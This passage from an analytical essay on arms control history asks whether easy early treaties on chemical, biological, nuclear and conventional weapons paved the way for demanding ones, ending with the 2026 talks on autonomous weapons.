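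Evidence that the biological ban brought the chemical one closer is just as hard to find. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections at short notice as part of Mikhail Gorbachev's wider change of policy. It agreed to inspections of its intermediate-range missiles the same year. In the speech *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, Ford (2021), a former senior American arms control official, likewise treats the easing of the Cold War as the condition for dismantling weapons of any kind. In 1990 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks.

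The weapons were also losing their value. Much of the American stockpile was old and some of it leaked, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of it. The Gulf War of 1991 suggested that a modern army could deter or survive a gas attack without gas of its own. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical retaliation once a treaty took effect. Iraq's earlier gas attacks had shown governments how dangerous the weapons could be if other countries had them. When the leading powers signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, they were giving up a weapon they no longer much wanted and feared others might acquire. Countries that saw more use for chemical weapons were slower to join. Egypt and North Korea stayed out, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack.

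The negotiators reused parts of the earlier agreements. They mentioned Article IX and the Geneva Protocol in the preamble, and worked in the same Geneva forum that had produced the biological treaty. The most useful part they reused was a drafting method called the general purpose criterion. Many poisons have peaceful uses, so a list of forbidden substances would either cripple industry or miss new weapons. The criterion instead bans all toxic substances except those held for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that suit that purpose. The biological convention had put this rule into force for germs and toxins. But experts at the League of Nations had worked it out for a draft disarmament treaty of 1932–34, as The Trench explains, so the drafters of 1993 could have found it without the biological treaty.

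The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to draw on nuclear safeguards, the 1987 INF missile treaty and trials of their own. British officials staged practice inspections at their own military sites and developed "managed access", in which the hosts may cover equipment or restrict what inspectors see if they can still show that they are complying. Rivals need this skill to give up valuable weapons, and governments learned it by preparing to give up chemical weapons. The chemical convention came into force in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

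### The treaty that nobody could check

The biological convention failed as its sceptics might have expected. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France thought this so inadequate that it refused to join until 1984. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government began hugely expanding its secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

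The United States and Britain gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union would have given up a lot if it had complied. It lost nothing by signing the ban, since nobody could check whether it complied. It behaved like the patient exploiters in the formal models. Some veterans of the Soviet programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which inspections might have disproved. According to Ford, Russia still has an illegal biological programme, and the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian research institutes over it in 2020. Russia denies having such a programme.

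The Soviet violation of the easy agreement on biological weapons may have helped the chemical talks. American officials suspected Soviet cheating from the Sverdlovsk outbreak onwards, and that suspicion strengthened their view that a chemical treaty needed inspectors.

CBW Events (2026), a series of reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie on the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, points out that biological weapons did not spread in the way many people had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It may deserve some, but Nixon's reasons for giving up these weapons applied to most other governments as well, and few would have built them without a treaty.

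Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add verification since the 1990s, partly because they had learned of the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. By then the chemical treaty offered a working model. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected the draft verification protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' secrets. Other governments did not go ahead without it. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a stock of bacteria is far easier to hide or regrow than thousands of tonnes of nerve agent. Having a respected inspectorate for chemical weapons did not remove these difficulties.

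Talks resumed after a review conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group made only modest progress in February 2026 (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026) but moved faster in August. By the end of that month, its members had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of their draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). That figure overstates their progress, because on verification the draft only lists subjects that later discussions might cover. The most concrete proposals are for two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. The group also works by consensus, so any single member can block the outcome.

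Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that the process could implode if they failed to agree in December. Their last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

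A few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would serve them better, and CBW Events names the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious choice. Its parties could set up investigations of alleged biological attacks without first settling the disputes over trade and technology that have held up the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Protocol forbids only the use of biological weapons, so it would not cover secret production like the Soviet Union's.

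## Case history: nuclear limits and inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on nuclear weapons far more than either had relied on chemical or biological weapons, but they still agreed to limit them, beginning with several minor agreements. Between 1959 and 1971, they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, and to stop testing them above ground. They limited their missiles in 1972 and began destroying them after 1987. Over the same period, inspections expanded from research stations in Antarctica to missiles at military bases. The early agreements may have made the later ones easier, but a change of Soviet leadership just before the deepest cuts and most intrusive inspections could also explain them.

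### Bans where nobody had plans

| Treaty | What it forbids | What it leaves free | Right of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Everything elsewhere | Any place, at any time |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Tests underground | None |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Missiles that only pass through space | Bases on the Moon, with notice |
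| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed more than 12 miles from shore | Submarines | Watching from outside, with anything closer left to negotiation |

Neither superpower had firm plans to put nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in orbit or on the seabed. A bomb in orbit would pass over its target only at certain times, and commanders would find it harder to control than a missile in a silo. Submarines could do whatever a bomb on the seabed could do, and could also move. The space treaty did not stop a missile that the Soviet Union was testing at the time, which would carry its warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed an orbit. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in November 1967 that this missile would not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union deployed it two years later.

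In *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), Alva Myrdal, the Swedish minister in charge of disarmament and one of the superpowers' sharpest critics, called such agreements "non-armament" rather than disarmament. But she thought the space treaty was a rare case of governments acting early enough to influence how a technology developed. The treaty may yet restrain a weapon that a state wants. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that would have to stay in orbit. Russia denied this, but vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban.

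The test ban of 1963 came closer to requiring a real sacrifice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent five years discussing a ban on all tests, which would have made new warheads hard to develop. None of them was keen to exempt underground tests. James Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the talks, recalls that Moscow expected the Americans and British to be better at testing underground, and that both sides knew other countries could develop a bomb that way.

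The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted to visit seven suspicious Soviet sites a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Exempting these tests removed the need for inspectors, but it also meant that both countries gave up much less. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963.

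The treaty's main benefit was less radioactive fallout. That October, President Kennedy said the country should take each step it could safely take. He said ending atmospheric tests was in the country's own interest because its citizens would breathe more easily. The Nation's *John F. Kennedy* quoted these remarks after his death. By his own account, then, he was not asking Americans to give up much.

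### From the early bans to missile limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best candidate for a major agreement that these bans made possible. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers lost little by it, since both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Some other countries gave up a real option, including Sweden, which had spent years preparing to build a bomb before it signed.

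But the idea was older than most of the bans. The Wilson Center's *Conference Report Swedish Disarmament Policy* recounts that Ireland presented a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the UN General Assembly in 1961, when the Antarctic Treaty was the only one of the bans in place. A dispute over West Germany then delayed agreement. The United States was planning a NATO force with nuclear weapons under shared control, and the Soviet Union would not accept anything that brought West Germany closer to having a bomb. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces the treaty to a deal the two superpowers worked out between 1964 and 1966, which left NATO's existing arrangements alone and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force.

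McDonnell compared this success with two failures. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Moscow rejected this "Open Skies" plan within two weeks. A moratorium on nuclear tests began in 1958 but ended nearly three years later, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. McDonnell concludes that rivals cooperate over nuclear risks when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think years ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. He does not list an earlier agreement as a condition, although he chose cases from this period partly because he thinks officials were then learning by trial and error.

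He also advises governments to keep a possible agreement separate from other disputes. In the game theory of linked agreements, separation has a drawback, because a country that cheats then has less to lose. American and Soviet officials seem to have worried more that other disputes would disrupt an agreement. They were about to announce talks on limiting missiles in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson called off the announcement. The talks began more than a year late.

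The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972. The freeze on missile launchers mostly fitted what both sides already planned, but they gave up more under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Soviet Union had a missile defence system around Moscow, the United States was building one, and both agreed not to defend their whole territory. The two governments were slow to use any momentum the 1963 test ban had created. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1970, the journalist I. F. Stone called the test ban the outstanding example of delusion in disarmament talks. He argued that negotiations on missiles could and should have started as soon as governments had signed it.

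Reconnaissance satellites did more to make the 1972 agreements possible, because they let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. The Soviet Union had tried to outlaw spy satellites during UN talks on space law, but it dropped the demand in 1963, after it had begun launching its own. Having its own satellites is enough to explain the change, without any carry-over from the space negotiations.

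The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in September 1961, came out of the test ban talks and outlasted them. Its first director, William Foster, led the American negotiators on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a later director, Gerard Smith, led them in the missile talks. Without the agency, the US government would probably still have negotiated, but with less expert staff.

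Later negotiators also copied text from the test ban, most often the clause that lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds this condition in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. It is also in the seabed treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The clause probably helped governments to sign demanding agreements, because they knew they could leave. The United States used it to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the intermediate-range treaty in 2019.

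### Whether the superpowers learned from each other

Governments might also have gained a better understanding of nuclear danger from the early agreements. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye looked for this kind of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, control of them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of each side's forces. He found different degrees of learning in each. The superpowers came to agree fairly well that nuclear war would be a disaster, that accidents were a shared danger and that other countries should not get the bomb, but they agreed much less about what forces to build.

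On this evidence, countries learned most where learning required the least restraint. A hotline or a safer lock on a warhead protects both sides without taking weapons from either. Learning can also help a country to arm. Nye mentions that the US Air Force decided it could safely keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after watching the Soviet Union do so.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty of 1991 in the name of "strategic stability", which American officials presented as a common principle. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the talks, argues that each side meant something different by the phrase and used it to advance its own agenda. Two governments can reach an agreement without learning the same lesson if each thinks the terms suit it.

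Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that small steps could produce trust if governments designed them to. In his plan, one side would publicly announce a modest concession, invite the other to respond, and carry it out whether or not the other had promised anything in return. It would then keep making varied and unpredictable gestures for some time, taking larger risks only as the rival reciprocated. Osgood called the plan "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. He argued that the superpowers already copied each other's hostile moves, so they might copy friendly ones too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's report of a talk he gave, records his early examples, which were the Soviet Union's release of the crew of an American reconnaissance plane and Kennedy's repeated statement that American spy flights over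 Soviet territory were over.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated the events of 1963 as a trial of this idea. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and signed the test ban in August. By autumn the exchange of concessions had stalled. In Etzioni's account, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes at length, the Kennedy administration worried that public hopes were too high, and it faced West German objections and an upcoming election. The Soviet Union had also begun to make offers of its own, which Washington had to match to avoid harming the improved relations.

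Kennedy's speech was not a planned trial of GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no further gestures in mind when he gave the speech. The two governments also had other reasons to cooperate. They had come close to war over Cuba the previous October, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Myrdal saw no natural connection between the Cuban crisis and a ban on fallout. She thought governments chose the test ban because it happened to be the measure they had prepared most.

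Her explanation gives the hopeful position some support. After five years of talks that had seemed fruitless, a treaty was nearly ready to sign when both leaders wanted one. But those talks were not practice on something trivial, because they had aimed at a total ban, which would have meant giving up something valuable.

Etzioni's account may end too early. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* notes that the exchange continued under President Johnson, with matching reductions in defence budgets, in troops in Central Europe and in the production of fissile material for weapons. But by then the United States had more fissile material than it needed, and neither side ever gave up anything that limited its future options. The signalling models suggest that neither government should have learned much about the other's intentions from gestures that required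 so little sacrifice. The exchange improved the mood, and slowed when the next step would have meant giving up something valuable.

### Myrdal's charge

Myrdal thought the easy treaties did little good and also caused harm. In 1967, negotiators in Geneva were considering four measures: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, ending all nuclear tests, stopping production of fissile material for weapons, and limiting missiles and missile defences. The nuclear powers actively promoted only the first, the non-proliferation treaty, which was the only one that did not require them to give something up.

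She called this choice a riddle. A complete test ban and an end to the production of fissile material would have worked just as well to stop new countries from building bombs, and would also have restrained the existing nuclear powers. Countries without the bomb were also less reluctant to sign such agreements. She wanted governments to negotiate the measures together. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* describes her paper as an early alternative to a system that allows some countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids others. She predicted that a non-proliferation treaty alone would reduce tension between the superpowers but leave smaller states resentful, and that the superpowers might feel free to begin a new phase of the arms race.

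By the time she published *The Game of Disarmament* in 1976, Myrdal believed that the superpowers were deliberately adopting half-measures to give an illusion of progress and keep the arms race going. Mary Kaldor, who studies war and disarmament, explains in AMC Insights (2026) that the book's title refers to disarmament being a game for the superpowers, though it was deadly serious for everyone else.

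The numbers fit her prediction. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, reaching about 70,000. Miller and Arbatov, in *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, class the period up to 1970 as one of unmanaged competition, even though governments signed the Antarctic, test ban, space and non-proliferation treaties during it. But growth after a treaty does not show that the treaty caused it, and the superpowers had strong reasons to build more weapons with or without the treaties.

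The test ban provides better evidence of crowding out. Fear of fallout had drawn much of the public into the campaign against nuclear weapons. After 1963 there was less fallout, so the public lost its most immediate reason to object to testing. The American campaign shrank, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban. The treaty probably did not displace a complete ban in 1963, because the dispute over inspections was already blocking one, but it may have reduced the pressure to settle that dispute afterward.

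Joseph Kruzel, an American political scientist who reviewed *The Game of Disarmament*, found its argument too simple. Myrdal set aside the contrast between Soviet secrecy and American openness, which Kruzel considered the main limit on what the two countries could agree to. He also objected to treating arms control and armament as opposites, since governments use both to make themselves safer. His point about secrecy is strong because it explains, without assuming a conspiracy, why negotiators kept choosing measures that needed no inspectors.

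Myrdal objected to small steps that required nothing from the countries with nuclear weapons, not to small steps in principle. In 1967 she expected progress on one disarmament measure to improve the chances of others, and she wanted scholars to work out which political changes each measure depended on.

### How inspection spread

The Soviet Union accepted unrestricted foreign inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and American inspectors who visited its stations there in January 1964 found scientists. Between 1959 and 1964, Soviet negotiators refused to allow more than three inspections a year at home to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. In these two cases, the governments agreed to unlimited inspection only where there was nothing to hide.

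The Antarctic example had some influence on space law. In 1960 Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that nations had declared Antarctica off limits to military preparations and could extend the principle to outer space. The treaty of 1967 gives its parties a right to visit each other's bases on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return. No such bases exist yet. The seabed treaty of 1971 gives no automatic right of entry. Access narrowed as the treaties covered places that mattered more to navies and air forces.

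The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a better example of starting small and growing. It came out of Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987), Nye said the United States hoped to use its exports as leverage to keep recipients' nuclear work peaceful. Countries accepted inspectors in return for reactors and fuel. A country with one small research reactor gave up little by promising not to make a bomb with it.

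The International Atomic Energy Agency wrote its first inspection rules in 1961, for small reactors only. In 1964 the United States opened a commercial power station in Massachusetts to the agency's inspectors, partly to give them practice. Over the next few years the agency extended its rules to large reactors and to plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore had an inspectorate with staff and working methods, and they made its inspections compulsory for every treaty member without nuclear weapons.

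This meets most of the test for carry-over. The modest arrangement came first, the parties reused its staff and methods, and some of them considered the new inspections a serious burden. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets, and the IAEA agreed to concentrate on a limited number of key points in each plant. It is harder to say whether the treaty would have happened without the IAEA. Western Europe already had its own nuclear inspectorate, so governments could have built another. Finke argues that governments put up with such unusual outside control because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and on that view fear of war mattered more than familiarity with the earlier arrangement.

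The nuclear powers, whose arsenals mattered most, never let the IAEA verify cuts in their own weapons. When the superpowers eventually inspected each other's missiles, they sent their own officers. The IAEA's routine inspections were designed to check the material that a country declared, and before 1991 they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Governments responded with stronger rules that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted them.

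Test-ban monitoring is the clearest case of later steps growing out of earlier ones, and Myrdal helped to begin it. She persuaded the Swedish government to pay for a seismological station at Hagfors, which could detect even small underground explosions and publish its readings. Her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (Myrdal, 1982), connected this work with later efforts to build an international network. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismologists from East and West to work out how countries could exchange their readings.

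Governments could take part in the group without committing to a ban. Its members ran a worldwide trial in 1984 and a larger one in 1991, and from 1995 they operated a prototype data centre near Washington. When governments agreed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they adopted much of this system, and the permanent centre in Vienna took over methods and software from the prototype. Ola Dahlman, the Swedish seismologist who had led the group since 1982, later chaired the committee that built the treaty's monitoring arrangements.

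The seismologists practised on earthquakes and other countries' explosions, since they had no abandoned weapon to inspect, and they worked on the exact problem that had blocked a complete ban in 1963. Their work shows that preparation can carry over to a later agreement, but it gives less support to the idea that governments need to give up something unimportant first. The United States and Russia had also stopped testing before 1996, so they gave up less by agreeing to a ban than they would have in the 1960s.

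### What Gorbachev changed

Europe also moved in small steps. In the 1975 Helsinki agreement, 35 governments promised to announce military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, a confidence-building measure with no inspectors. At Stockholm in September 1986, the same countries lowered the threshold to 13,000 and gave each other the right to inspect suspicious military activity at short notice, and the host could not refuse. American officers used this right at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. Goodby, who had worked on the test ban talks more than twenty years earlier, led the American delegation at Stockholm until 1985.

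In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The Stockholm inspections began too close to the treaty to have served as practice for it. The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspecting missiles before the first Stockholm inspection took place.

A single change of policy explains both. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped nuclear tests that August. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* contrasts him with Khrushchev and Brezhnev. Khrushchev had often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool in the struggle against capitalism, whereas Gorbachev thought that neither superpower could be secure unless both were. Within about two and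 a half years he agreed to kinds of inspection that Soviet governments had refused for more than a quarter of a century, a change too sudden to have come from gradually accumulated practice.

Earlier work still shaped what Gorbachev could do with his new policy. In 1981 the United States had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, so he could accept an existing offer. The Helsinki countries already had a forum and a system of notices that they could strengthen. Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet physicist who arranged the American seismologists' visit, had spent years discussing arms control with Western scientists. Nye's account of learning allows for this, since he thought a change of power within a country affects whose lessons count. Some people had already learned these lessons under Brezhnev, but they did not decide policy.

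Negotiators can revive a good proposal years after it failed, even if no one has practised it in the meantime. In 1992, NATO members and former members of the Soviet bloc signed a treaty allowing unarmed observation flights over each other's territory, a version of the Open Skies plan that Moscow had rejected in 1955. No minor agreement had sustained interest in the idea during those 37 years.

American behaviour in 1987 also suggests that a lack of practice was not the main obstacle. The United States had demanded the right to inspect any Soviet site at any time. When the Soviet government began to agree, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and allied countries. They feared what those inspectors might see, as the Soviet government had before them, and reduced their demand.

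After 1987, inspectors did build on earlier practice. The treaty's parties posted inspectors permanently outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. American inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile with three warheads from a permitted one with a single warhead, without opening the container. START kept the post at Votkinsk, and under New START, its 2010 successor, a host could cover the warheads on a missile while visitors counted them. These techniques helped countries prove compliance while revealing little else, and proposals for AI agreements still draw on such practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes challenge inspections to find hidden computer chips. But inspectors developed the nuclear techniques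 under treaties that already required the parties to give up valuable weapons.

### What was left by the end of 2026

The agreements that limited American and Russian nuclear forces have now ended. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, lists the loss of the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and New START in February 2026. The United States also left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, as HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre, notes, and Russia followed.

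New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to Perry World House, the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal were key obstacles to preserving the treaty. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump turned him down. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded just after the treaty lapsed. In early December, Kimball could find no negotiations under way.

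The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members ended their 2026 review conference in May without a consensus, as they had at the two previous conferences. The chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, and still not all members accepted it. Because the conferences work by consensus, these failures are a poor measure of support for the treaty itself, but the resentment that Myrdal predicted in 1967 has been a regular part of the meetings.

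On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence at Geneva in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Kimball notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, used the sentence in 2022 and also said then that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons. Deep nuclear cuts followed the 1985 statement, but the last nuclear limits had already expired when the leaders repeated it in 2026.

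The Antarctic, space, seabed and partial test ban treaties all remain in force. Few governments have wanted to do what these treaties forbid, so they have had little reason to leave. This selection effect is a simpler explanation for the treaties' survival than the success of small steps. If a record of kept promises made governments more willing to keep more demanding ones, the treaties that limited missiles might have survived too, but they did not.

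Those treaties may have had a lasting effect even though they have ended. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, compared with about 70,000 in 1986, and a country that has destroyed a missile must pay to build another. But the loss of the treaties shows that restraint can be reversed. An agreement may make the next one easier for twenty years and then lapse when a war starts or a third power begins to catch up.

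The inspection bodies that have lasted belong to many countries and have their own staff. The IAEA still inspects nuclear material. The test-ban network still operates, although its treaty has never entered into force because the United States and several other required countries have not ratified it. American and Russian missile inspectors worked for their own governments, and their visits ended when those governments stopped cooperating. An international staff may make an inspectorate harder to close, but the great powers have also had less reason to close the IAEA and the test-ban network, which leave their existing arsenals alone.

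## Case history: landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) comes close to a direct test of carry-over. Its members first used it to ban weapons that hardly any of them wanted, and later tried to use it for weapons that some of them want very much. Governments adopted the convention in 1980 as a framework, with each ban in a separate protocol that a member can accept or refuse. The convention now has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one.

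### Fragments and lasers

Even in 1980, the original protocols were strictest on the weapon with the least military value. Protocol I, a single sentence, forbids weapons whose main effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as splinters of glass or plastic. Hardly any army used such weapons, and metal fragments did the same job. The other two protocols set much looser rules for landmines and incendiary weapons, which armies used a great deal. Armies could still lay mines if they took precautions to protect civilians, and could still use incendiary weapons against enemy troops.

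The ban on blinding lasers took longer. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held several meetings of doctors, lawyers and military experts. By 1995 the US Army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The US government opposed a ban at first but changed its policy that September. The next month, members adopted Protocol IV in Vienna, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

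The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle an enemy, and they do not break the rule if a laser meant for another purpose happens to blind someone. The United States therefore made only a small sacrifice. It cancelled a programme and gave up one product, but kept nearly every military use of the technology. It also had something to gain, because cheap blinding lasers would have threatened its own pilots and gunners if others had acquired them.

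### Whether lasers are a good precedent

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners who cite the laser ban as a model point out that governments acted out of moral revulsion and because they expected harm, before large numbers of soldiers had been blinded. The American reversal also shows that a major power can drop its opposition quickly. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons differ from lasers, but thinks the differences make a ban more urgent, because machines that choose their own targets would endanger far more people.

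That answers the question of whether a ban is needed, but the critics doubt that states would agree to one. Crootof argued in 2015 that blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had other ways to achieve the same ends and because the ban was narrow and clear. Autonomous weapons may do things that no other weapon can, and some weapons with considerable autonomy were already in service when Crootof wrote. The legal scholar Sean Watts reached a similar view by asking why states have accepted regulation of some weapons and resisted it for others. The factors he considered included how effective a weapon is, how widely armies have deployed it and whether doctors can treat the injuries. Blinding lasers do badly on most of these factors, so states could accept a ban, but autonomous weapons look more like the weapons that states have resisted regulating.

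In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones on lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty can describe a mine or a laser as an object, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many existing weapons by changing the software. They therefore advised campaigners to seek a requirement for human control over attacks instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also advised against relying on the argument that autonomous weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better sensors and software could weaken that argument but not the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

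These critics make a better case than the campaigners on the narrow question of precedent. The laser ban shows that states can act early when they expect to lose little, but few people dispute that. The critics' forecast was also tested fairly, because the convention's members spent the following years discussing autonomous weapons in the same forum under the same rule.

### Thirteen years of talks

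The members decided in 2013 to discuss the subject, held their first meeting of experts in 2014 and later set up a formal expert group. The group's instructions changed slowly. The 2021 review conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the members told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025).

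The Dutch chair of the group turned these elements into a draft text. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Meanwhile, the convention itself was barely functioning. Its members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the meetings.

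The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese newspaper article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. It excludes weapons for which a person has chosen the specific target and the time of the attack. The report recommends that armed forces keep lethal autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit where and for how long they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. It also states that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

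The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on any prohibition. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. Members again agreed more easily on what required little change.

### The review conference of November 2026

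The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most of the countries taking part wanted a binding treaty, but published counts differ because they measure different things:

- At the midpoint of the conference, the campaign coalition counted 98 countries in favour, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
- The same coalition put worldwide support at 130 countries and opposition at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia, as Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported.
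- On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The vote in New York produced the largest figure, but the countries were voting for less, since an instrument need not be binding. The count of 98 is the best measure of how many countries at the conference wanted a treaty.

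Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama arrived wanting a draft protocol within a year. The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the final decision.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
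|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
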